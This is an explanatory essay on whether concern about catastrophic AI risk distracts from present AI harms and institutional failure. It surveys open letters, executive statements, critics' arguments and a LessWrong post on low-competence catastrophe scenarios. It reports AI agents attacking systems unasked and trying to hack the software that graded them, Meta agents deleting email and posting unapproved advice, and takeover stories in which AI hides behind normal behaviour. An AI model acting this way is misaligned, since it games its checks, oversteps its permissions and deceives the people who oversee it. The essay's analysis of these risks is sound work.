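# Does attention to catastrophic AI risk compete with attention to near-term risk and institutional failure?

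## What the dispute is about

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) fear a catastrophe, in which AI systems, or people using them, kill vast numbers of people or take control of the world away from humanity. Others point to harm that AI systems already do, for example to job applicants whom software wrongly rejects, or to artists whose work companies copy without paying. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harm. Its opponents reply that the two concerns can grow together, and some hold that each strengthens the other. Another view is that the neglected danger lies in the companies and governments that deal with AI, which may be too complacent, too badly organised or too poorly equipped to prevent harm of any size.

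*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that the tension had existed for several years before open letters and press coverage drew attention to it in 2023. It intensified again in September 2026.

### The letters of 2023

The first of the two texts that set off the argument was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The institute's staff, who wrote the letter after consulting outside researchers, asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that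 might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for capable new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

Critics thought the rest of the letter overshadowed these passages. The reply that most defined the dispute came on 31 March from four researchers whose paper on the dangers of language models, "Stochastic Parrots", the institute had cited in support. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations but objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, naming exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing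 their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage were also "deeply concerning", and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

The other text was a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies. The organisers kept it short because, according to the preamble to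 the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might overcome this obstacle.

The sentence that people signed was short, and it left out the organisers' view that the world must also deal with the harm AI is already doing. That view appeared instead in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They also asked for institutions that could reduce existing risks and meet new ones, a request similar to one made in the pause letter two months earlier.

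### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The heads of the AI companies led the argument when it resumed. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as AFP and Reuters reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. There had also been the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that graded their work.

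On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. The essay proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Pacing" meant slowing progress without halting it. Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

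Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay that day, within what Berkowitz called "nine startling hours" in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that he pushed back against any coordinated slowdown. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

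Critics raised the old objection again at once. Two days before the essay, Marcus (2026) had already complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world was making matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a convenient way to avoid harms that everyone knows about. She pointed to data centres and AI in war, neither of which Gebru and colleagues had listed three years before. Timnit Gebru herself told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that claims of existential risk were overblown and that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Some on the left disagreed, including Leigh Phillips, who argued in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is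 AI Risk* (2026) that both the hype and the dangers are real.

Some of the suspicion came from people with no evident interest in present harms. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. This charge is about motive and is easy to confuse with the distraction hypothesis, which is about effects. An executive who is sincere about catastrophe could still draw attention away from biased software, and a cynical one could draw none away.

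### Catastrophe, present harm and institutional failure

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to design and release a deadly virus. Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk: the chance of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Public debate often mixes up these two risks and lesser disasters. The swarm in Amodei's essay, for example, might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that damage alone would not be catastrophic in this sense. The worry about catastrophe is that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

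Near-term harm is harm that existing AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs or wrongful use by the state. One example is a bank's software turning down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. But Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "near-term" can make those who care about them sound short-sighted. Catastrophe might also be near if Amodei's estimate is roughly right. The size of the harm is a better dividing line. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) roughly follow this division, separating bias, surveillance and economic harm from large-scale terrorism, war and harm from autonomous AI, though they want a single field to study both.

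Institutional failure is an umbrella term for three troubles that often occur together but need different remedies.

Organisational complacency is the habit of ignoring warnings or skipping checks because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. Amodei says the Hugging Face incident was "easy to dismiss" because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A company that dismissed it for those reasons would be complacent.

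Bureaucratic dysfunction occurs when rules, incentives or divided responsibilities stop an organisation from correcting an error it could have seen. In an invented example, clerks in a benefits office notice that a fraud-detection program keeps flagging honest families. Only the purchasing department may ask the supplier for a change, and it is accountable for cost, not accuracy. The errors continue even though everyone does their job as written.

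Institutional capacity is the staff, skill, money, information and legal power that a body needs to do its job, and a failure of capacity is a shortage of these. A hypothetical regulator with four engineers and no right to inspect a model before its release might be alert and well run and still fail. Speed is also part of capacity. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

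Institutional failure is a present problem, but near-term harm is only one of the effects it can cause. If nobody reads the incident reports that staff file at a bank, a few hundred people may lose loans they deserved. The same failing at an AI laboratory could do far more harm, because the unread report may concern agents that have learned to copy themselves onto outside machines. Near-term harm can also occur without institutional failure. A fraudster with a voice-cloning tool can cheat a pensioner even in a country with excellent police.

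Most studies that bear on the distraction hypothesis, including the survey experiments, measure worry about problems like bias or job loss, but not concern about understaffed regulators or unheeded warnings. Even if fear of extinction leaves people's concern about bias intact, it could still reduce their concern about institutional failure.

### Four levels at which displacement could occur

"Attention" can mean several things, and they are not scarce in the same way. One is how much a person worries. Someone who reads about human extinction might come to care less about biased hiring software, but they need not, because the amount a person can worry is not fixed. A reader who becomes alarmed about AI in general may worry more about everything it does.

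Public and media attention is more limited. A front page has room for only a few stories, so one about rogue AI agents can displace one about benefits software. But editors may give AI as a whole more coverage if they see that readers want it.

Competition for research funding depends on whose money it is. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between projects. A donor who would otherwise have given nothing to AI work can fund research on catastrophic risk without taking money from work on near-term risk and institutional failure. However, the researchers the donor hires may have left other work to do it.

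The last level is law and state capacity, where legislative time, officials' expertise and agency staff are scarce. In September 2026, according to Berkowitz, members of the US Congress were "begging" House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session so that it could act on AI. Whether such a demand displaced anything depends on what the members would otherwise have done with the time.

A result at one level need not hold at another. Readers may go on worrying about bias while editors drop the subject. A ministry may move its few technical experts from consumer protection to testing advanced models without any change in news coverage or public opinion. The effects can even be opposite. For example, alarming coverage of catastrophic risk could crowd out reporting on present harms but also frighten a legislature into passing a law that deals with those harms. Critics' complaints often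 span more than one level. Gebru and colleagues objected both to where the pause letter steered public discussion and to where it might lead regulators, and these two complaints need separate evidence.

### The displacement rate

Competition means that more attention or money for one concern leaves less for the other than it would otherwise have had. Complementarity means that more for one raises the attention, money or effectiveness of work on the other. If neither happens, the two are independent. The displacement rate puts these on one scale. It is the amount of resources that near-term or institutional work loses for each unit added to work on catastrophic risk:

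displacement rate = (what the other work would have received − what it did receive) ÷ (increase in catastrophic-risk work)

A positive rate means the two kinds of attention compete, a rate of zero means they are independent, and a negative rate means they complement each other. The distraction hypothesis is that the rate is positive.

In a made-up example, spending on catastrophic risk rises by $50 million, and spending on institutional work ends the year at $90 million when it would otherwise have reached $105 million. Institutional work has lost $15 million, so the rate is 15/50 = 0.3, or thirty cents for every dollar added. If institutional spending had ended the year at $115 million instead, it would have gained $10 million, and the rate would be −10/50 = −0.2.

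The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, not with the year before. Suppose institutional spending in this example had started at 80 million and grown to 90 million while spending on catastrophic risk also grew. The rate would still be 0.3, even though anyone looking at the two budgets would see both rise and conclude that there was no conflict. A budget can also shrink for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

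Nobody observes the 105 million. It has to be estimated, and much of the evidence each side offers includes no such estimate. For instance, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO had used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. If so, that looks like complementarity. But the report comes from the institute itself, and it does not establish how hard UNESCO would have pressed its members without the letter.

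The rate may also differ by direction. If governments added 50 million to institutional work and spending on catastrophic risk was 5 million lower as a result, the rate in that direction would be 0.1, even if the rate in the other direction were 0.3. Donors devoted to preventing extinction may not change their plans when a ministry hires inspectors, but a surge of alarm about extinction might well lead donors with broader interests to move their money.

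This arithmetic works better for money than for most things. Researchers can count articles or points on a survey scale, but laws have no natural unit, and researchers cannot add a rate in dollars to one in newspaper stories. A rate in dollars also misses changes in effectiveness. If a test built for catastrophic risks let a consumer regulator check twice as many products on the same budget, the rate would be zero even though the regulator had gained.

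The rate measures what moved but does not show whether the move was wise. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within a decade could accept a rate of 0.3, or even of 1. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary might object to the 50 million even at a rate of −0.2, believing the money would have done more good if donors had given it to institutions directly. Bristow and colleagues regard disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control as arguably one of the root differences between the two camps, and measuring displacement will not settle it.

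## The case that the two concerns compete

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in 2023, makes one of the most careful arguments for the distraction hypothesis. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to calling extinction a "global priority" because, they argued, doing so "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity, and from biased decisions and misuse by authoritarian governments. They did not want research on extinction to stop, and they thought most people raising the alarm were sincere.

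### What runs out

Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only a certain number of laws a year, academics can think about only so much, and research funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public can focus on one subject. They compare AI with asteroids. An asteroid impact could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and spending more would take money from problems such as climate change.

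They also claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". Training people to resist AI-run scams, for example, would also give them some protection against a manipulative superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), but guessing at a superintelligence's tactics gives a regulator nothing to do today. Some rules might even do damage. Limiting the open release of AI models could help to contain a dangerous system but also hamper efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

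The fact that attention is finite is only weak evidence that attention to extinction is taken from present AI harms. If governments and donors add $50 million to work on extinction and the world's total budget is fixed, something else loses $50 million. That could be research on biased lending, but it could equally be a new chatbot or a stretch of motorway. Richards and colleagues expect climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration to lose attention too, and the more widely the loss spreads, the less of it falls on present AI harms. They also allow that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers to AI safety in general, which would lower the displacement rate further. Finite attention makes a positive rate plausible, but the rate could be 0.9 or 0.02.

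### A sum that always favours extinction

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp give a reason to expect the higher figure. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They think current accountability work and longer-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but that this "breaks down" once people treat extinction as categorically more important than present harm. They blame longtermism, the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate present decisions.

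The problem is that longtermists multiply the size of an outcome by its probability, and count everyone who might ever live. If a quadrillion people could live in the future, a hypothetical project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average. A rival project that is certain to protect 100,000 families from wrongly losing their benefits would rank lower, however well it was designed.

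Müller and Spielkamp reject both the probabilities and the magnitudes that longtermists multiply to compare risks. The probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, not observed frequencies like those from coin tosses. And on the rights-based ethics the two authors favour, no number, however large, can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causes, though they admit this needs empirical research. Violations of human rights might erode democracy, and an eroded democracy might fail to coordinate against a threat to its existence. They say longtermists give this path through institutional failure far less attention than rogue AI.

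A person can put extinction first without being a longtermist. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Marcus quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Ten per cent of the eight billion people alive today is 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The objection to longtermism therefore does not apply to many of the people who are now most alarmed. The worry that extinction risk displaces attention to other problems remains, because anyone who believes Hubinger's figure has an even simpler reason to put everything else second.

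### Companies and the terms of debate

Another version of the hypothesis is about who benefits. Part of Lennard's complaint in September 2026 was that the company heads issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against AI's actual effects, with mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. Lennard sets aside what the executives really believe, so the argument does not require them to be lying. But the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation had both just happened, which could also explain the timing. To show displacement, Lennard would need evidence that the campaigns against data centres lost coverage or support they would otherwise have had, and the article offers none.

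Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Branko Marcetic similarly argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that a fixation on future superintelligence makes people forget what flawed AI is doing already. In his main example, a US military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and its output falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support an armed boarding before officials looked into the report and called off the operation. The example is awkward evidence of distraction, though, because CNN published the story on 18 September, at the height of the argument about extinction. The incident also risked war between nuclear powers, so it is hard to class as only a present harm or only a catastrophic risk.

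Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of powerful digital minds also misplaces blame, because it makes software look like an agent in its own right when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) applied this argument to the Hugging Face incident, which many reports described as a model going "rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off, engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

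On this account, the incident got plenty of attention, but people discussed what the machine wanted when they should have asked why nobody was watching it. This version of the distraction hypothesis bears most directly on organisational complacency. It is only partly right about 2026, however, because Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access would put the companies themselves under closer inspection.

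Some critics also point to financial incentives. Müller and Spielkamp argue that AI companies lose nothing by discussing extinction, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the fear may be sincere but holds that it still advertises the product, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation seems capable of routine tasks such as handling email. Marcus goes further and says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone warns of doom.

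In September, however, the Nasdaq index slid 1% on the Monday after the company heads called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD's fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). One day's fall counts against Marcus's "each time", but it does not refute Serazio, because investors were reacting to a proposal to build AI more slowly as well as to a warning about its power.

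### Who is in the room

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial against what it called "fearmongering narratives". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first was that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes others. A group of academic ethicists also accused industry leaders of monopolising the debate, as reported in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

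This kind of dominance could displace discussion of present harms even if attention were unlimited. A committee that hears only from people who build AI will learn about the problems those people find interesting. A content moderator with post-traumatic stress, one of the people Gebru and colleagues say should have a voice, would raise different problems.

Politicians may also prefer to discuss future risks. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that leaders use talk of extinction to draw attention away from their failure to deal with AI's present problems. Müller and Spielkamp give an example of influence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This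 is good evidence that the funder had access. A hearing or bill on present harms that Heinrich's office dropped as a result would be evidence of displacement, but Müller and Spielkamp do not identify one.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Most of these claims appeared in opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues set out to turn them into an argument that somebody could test. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They call the result the Distraction Argument:

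1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harm that AI causes today.

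Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the real harm that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rush of development then produced the fear. This is their best point, and it applies equally to what Marcus later wrote about venture capital. An impressive new model makes investors more eager and worried people more worried, so investment and fear can rise together even if neither affects the other.

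They are also persuasive about why executives are so prominent. Tobacco and energy companies dominated policy on their own industries, usually by playing down the risks, so wealth and power are enough to explain the executives' prominence. The claim about self-regulation had become hard to maintain by September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for government-backed oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. But those calls don't answer Gebru's charge of regulatory capture, because a company may welcome rules that it expects to shape. The reconstruction ties the critics to the claim about self-regulation, which makes them easier to answer than they should be.

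The rebuttal gives little good evidence on whether companies steer debate towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024. But an apology after a scandal is poor evidence of what companies choose to talk about. They also cite OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's staff agreements stopped employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Whatever was true in 2024, the company heads' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 were mainly about future dangers, so companies now do frame the debate around the future. A further reply has held up better, namely that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation because the public and policymakers may immediately demand more of it.

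The evidence about politicians is dated as well. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These cases show that politicians were not concerned only with future risks. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and legislators had already spent time on the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it.

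Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and citing a 2023 analysis of web searches and funding for AI ethics. They concede "some" distraction. For instance, someone worried about bias may want to clean up the data that developers use to train a model, while someone worried about extinction may think this useless. They also accept that the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 emphasised existential risk, and compare it to climate summits that put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But a summit has a fixed agenda and only a few days, so this looks like a case of one subject displacing another.

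More seriously, attention to present harms could have held steady or grown, as Swoboda and colleagues conclude, even if attention to catastrophic risk displaced some of it. The list of four effects also leaves out finite attention, which Richards and colleagues emphasize most. Swoboda and colleagues therefore show that critics had not proved their case by 2024, but not that nothing was displaced. Some critics have nevertheless given up the argument, including Arvind Narayanan, who had written in 2023 that other AI risks were much more urgent.

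### How unlikely must a disaster be?

Talk of extinction might deserve the attention it gets, even if it takes that attention from other things. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accused *Nature*'s editors of overlooking a basic rule of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before it can be safely ignored.

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, illustrates the rule with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price borrows a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious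 accidents a year, the risk per flight is

3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million.

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and calls it a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Price's bound. The comparison is rough, because the aviation figure is for one flight and nobody has said what the equivalent of one flight is for AI. But the gap is so large that a better unit would probably not close it.

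Price therefore concludes that setting the risk aside requires extreme confidence, while keeping it under review does not. Richards and colleagues would call this a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because being wrong would bring an infinite loss, which outweighs everything else however improbable it is. Price answers that this objection works against arguments based on tiny probabilities, and the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Müller and Spielkamp could reply that these are only guesses, but the Challenger engineers' estimates were also guesses to a degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either.

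Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop discussing extinction, but a weaker one to Richards and colleagues, who accept that some research should continue and object only to its priority. The rule determines which risks to consider, but not how many resources each should get. On competition for resources, Price says that a community working on both kinds of risk would waste less than two separate ones. That is sensible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

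### Arguments that rest on slow progress

A few critics base the distraction hypothesis on the state of the technology. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, as of November 2025, no one had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or dangerous aims that developers could not correct, all of which a machine takeover would require. He also saw diminishing returns. Annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concluded that talk of extinction misdirects funding, helps dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules, and leads the public to accept present harm in order to avoid an apocalypse.

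The test scores were always weak evidence of a slowdown, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100%. Progress also did not stall in the following year, which brought the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's report that AI was speeding up its own development. These events are still a long way from a takeover, and if Melanie Mitchell is right, an attentive engineer could have ended the Hugging Face attack. But El Louadi can no longer cite a lack of progress to argue that present harms should come first.

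Richards and colleagues' premise about AI's physical limits has held up better. They argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, and that robotics lags far behind software, so people would have many chances to step in before AI could do without them. The agents of 2026 did run on computers that people had built and powered. However, this premise is reassuring only about extinction, because a swarm of AIs that took over the internet, as Amodei fears, could do enormous damage without robots.

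### The reverse charge

Some people who fear extinction believe their own cause is losing out to near-term concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI would kill everyone, has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to prevent this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that campaigns about AI ethics had made "safety" such a hated word in the US administration and much of Congress that it was hard to get a hearing for anything under that name. He thought many of these officials were quite willing to consider extinction once somebody had a chance to explain it. His complaint is about reputation more than money, and he does not think the two concerns generally compete.

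Others in this camp reverse the asymmetry that Richards and colleagues claim. They say that halting the development of more powerful AI would also give governments time to deal with job losses and concentrated power. But a company that removed bias from its models would be no closer to controlling a superintelligence, they argue, and the work might have used up money and talented people that research on control needed. Both claims assume that the speaker's preferred policy would work. A halt that governments failed to enforce would not help people losing their jobs, and training against scams might be useless against a superintelligence.

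The reverse charge, that attention to near-term risk takes attention away from catastrophic risk, rests mostly on the impressions of people inside one movement. Officials who disliked the word "safety" may have picked up that dislike from campaigns about bias, or they may have disliked regulation from the start. Interviews with the officials and their staff could help distinguish between these explanations.

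## The case that incompetent institutions are the neglected danger

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Kendiukhov (2026) argues that people who study AI catastrophe neglect low-competence scenarios, in which moderately capable AI causes a catastrophe because people and institutions respond badly. The post appeared in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI catastrophe discuss it.

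Kendiukhov also fears superintelligence. He calls the danger "super real" and expects it to kill us if we survive long enough to meet it. The competition he alleges is therefore over which catastrophes people study, and does not involve near-term harms such as biased lending or wrongful debts. Research on how a ministry might ignore a warning about dangerous AI would count as work on both catastrophic risk and institutional failure.

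### Brilliant AI or careless people

Well-known takeover stories such as *AI 2027* and *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* have different plots, but Kendiukhov finds the same devices in most of them. The AI hides behind normal behaviour, gets people to do what it cannot do itself, runs many copies of itself at once, and turns to engineered germs or nanotechnology near the end. He suspects that the writers had in mind sceptics who doubt that AI could defeat people who are paying attention. To persuade them, a story has to show an AI brilliant enough to do it.

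Kendiukhov describes the question in these stories as "could a sufficiently intelligent AI beat a reasonably competent civilization?" He would rather ask whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that is bad at responding to new technology. He means an AI that is slightly better than people in the fields that matter and can do original science, but cannot rapidly make itself much stronger.

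In his main example, AIs of this kind work with human sympathisers on a deadly virus. The research is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who are worried can't stop it, and those who could are busy, have been persuaded by interested parties that the worry is overblown, or are helping. Elsewhere he imagines a ministry phoning a laboratory to demand that it switch off its safety filters, and safety techniques that nobody uses because they would raise costs by 2%.

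The quality of the response could greatly change the risk, even if the AI's capabilities stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous project has to get past five independent checks, such as a supplier's review of a DNA order and a laboratory's search of its own logs. If each check catches 90% of such projects, the chance that one gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each check catches only half, the chance is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. The outlook is worse when checks aren't independent, and real ones seldom are, because a government that underfunds one inspectorate has often underfunded the others too.

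Kendiukhov lists blunders by AI companies as evidence that people would respond badly. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's training reward. Human raters were following company instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. Another agent at Meta posted advice without approval, and after an employee acted on it, staff could temporarily see sensitive data they weren't authorized to see.

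Most organisations make mistakes, and people corrected these fairly quickly. A better sign of incompetence is how long a mistake lasts after somebody could have seen it. Only one of Kendiukhov's examples clearly involves managers rejecting a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign spies, and that its personnel department called his concerns racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later fired him. His account is one side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, it is much closer to the scenario than the runaway email agent is.

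Kendiukhov also predicted that people would ignore or play down early warnings. The 2026 Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for this. Staff at OpenAI were apparently not watching their own agents, which fits the prediction. But Amodei used the incident to argue for a slowdown that several of his rivals endorsed, even though it did little damage.

### Would incompetence stop the AI too?

Readers of the post disputed how new the idea was. One pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, does not think the US government in that story is competent. Another granted that many scenarios assume some incompetence, "just not enough of it". Kendiukhov names two partial forerunners. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Andrew Critch imagined competing companies automating,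 each taking steps that look acceptable, until governments can no longer keep up with an economy that has stopped serving people. In Kendiukhov's version, the AI's aims are plainly bad and anyone can see what it is doing, but the response is inadequate.

Another reader argued that incompetence might protect people as well as endanger them. Building more powerful AI depends on chip factories, research laboratories and reliable software. If AI filled the internet with scams, viruses and faulty code, AI development might stop. If AI doesn't rapidly improve itself, many possible disasters would wreck the factories but leave survivors.

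This is a good objection to treating low-competence scenarios as extinction risks, but a weaker one to treating them as catastrophic risks, because a disaster could kill a great many people before it closed the world's chip factories. An engineered virus would also keep spreading after the factories closed.

The readers also differed over the remedy. One thought that people who take low-competence scenarios seriously generally want to pause AI development, and that hardly anyone looks for other ways to prepare for incompetence. If so, Kendiukhov may be right about a gap in research. He hopes that studying such scenarios would turn up cheap precautions and dispel the comforting but false belief that everyone is safe until a very powerful AI exists. Another reader hoped for a near miss serious enough to make organisations more careful, and Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which people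 survive probably include one. But an organisation learns from a near miss only if somebody notices and reports it and somebody else acts on the report.

### Overconfidence in mediocre AI

A low-competence scenario does not need hostile AI. In one short story, intended as a warning and explicitly not as a forecast, a corporation buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. The new buildings look impressive and cost little, but they have black mould, unbearable summer heat and nowhere to put a boiler. Businesses and governments then do the same in other professions, dismissing experts who object as people protecting their jobs. Finally, an official orders a new AI early-warning system for nuclear weapons, which performs well in over a million hours of simulated tests. A few months after engineers connect it to the launch system, it mistakes a cluster of escaped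 balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

Research on giving AI harmless goals might stop Kendiukhov's virus project, but it would not prevent the balloon accident, because the warning system has no harmful goal. The system is bad at its job, and people should not have given it that job. Friendly AI might even make such accidents more likely by encouraging people to trust it.

In the story, people who fear extinction keep announcing that superintelligence is about to arrive, which suits the corporation's sales pitch. They also blame every breakdown on rogue AI, when the cause is often that somebody has sacked the people who knew how to do the work. The story illustrates the distraction hypothesis by showing how talk of extinction could hide institutional failure, but as fiction it is not evidence that this happens.

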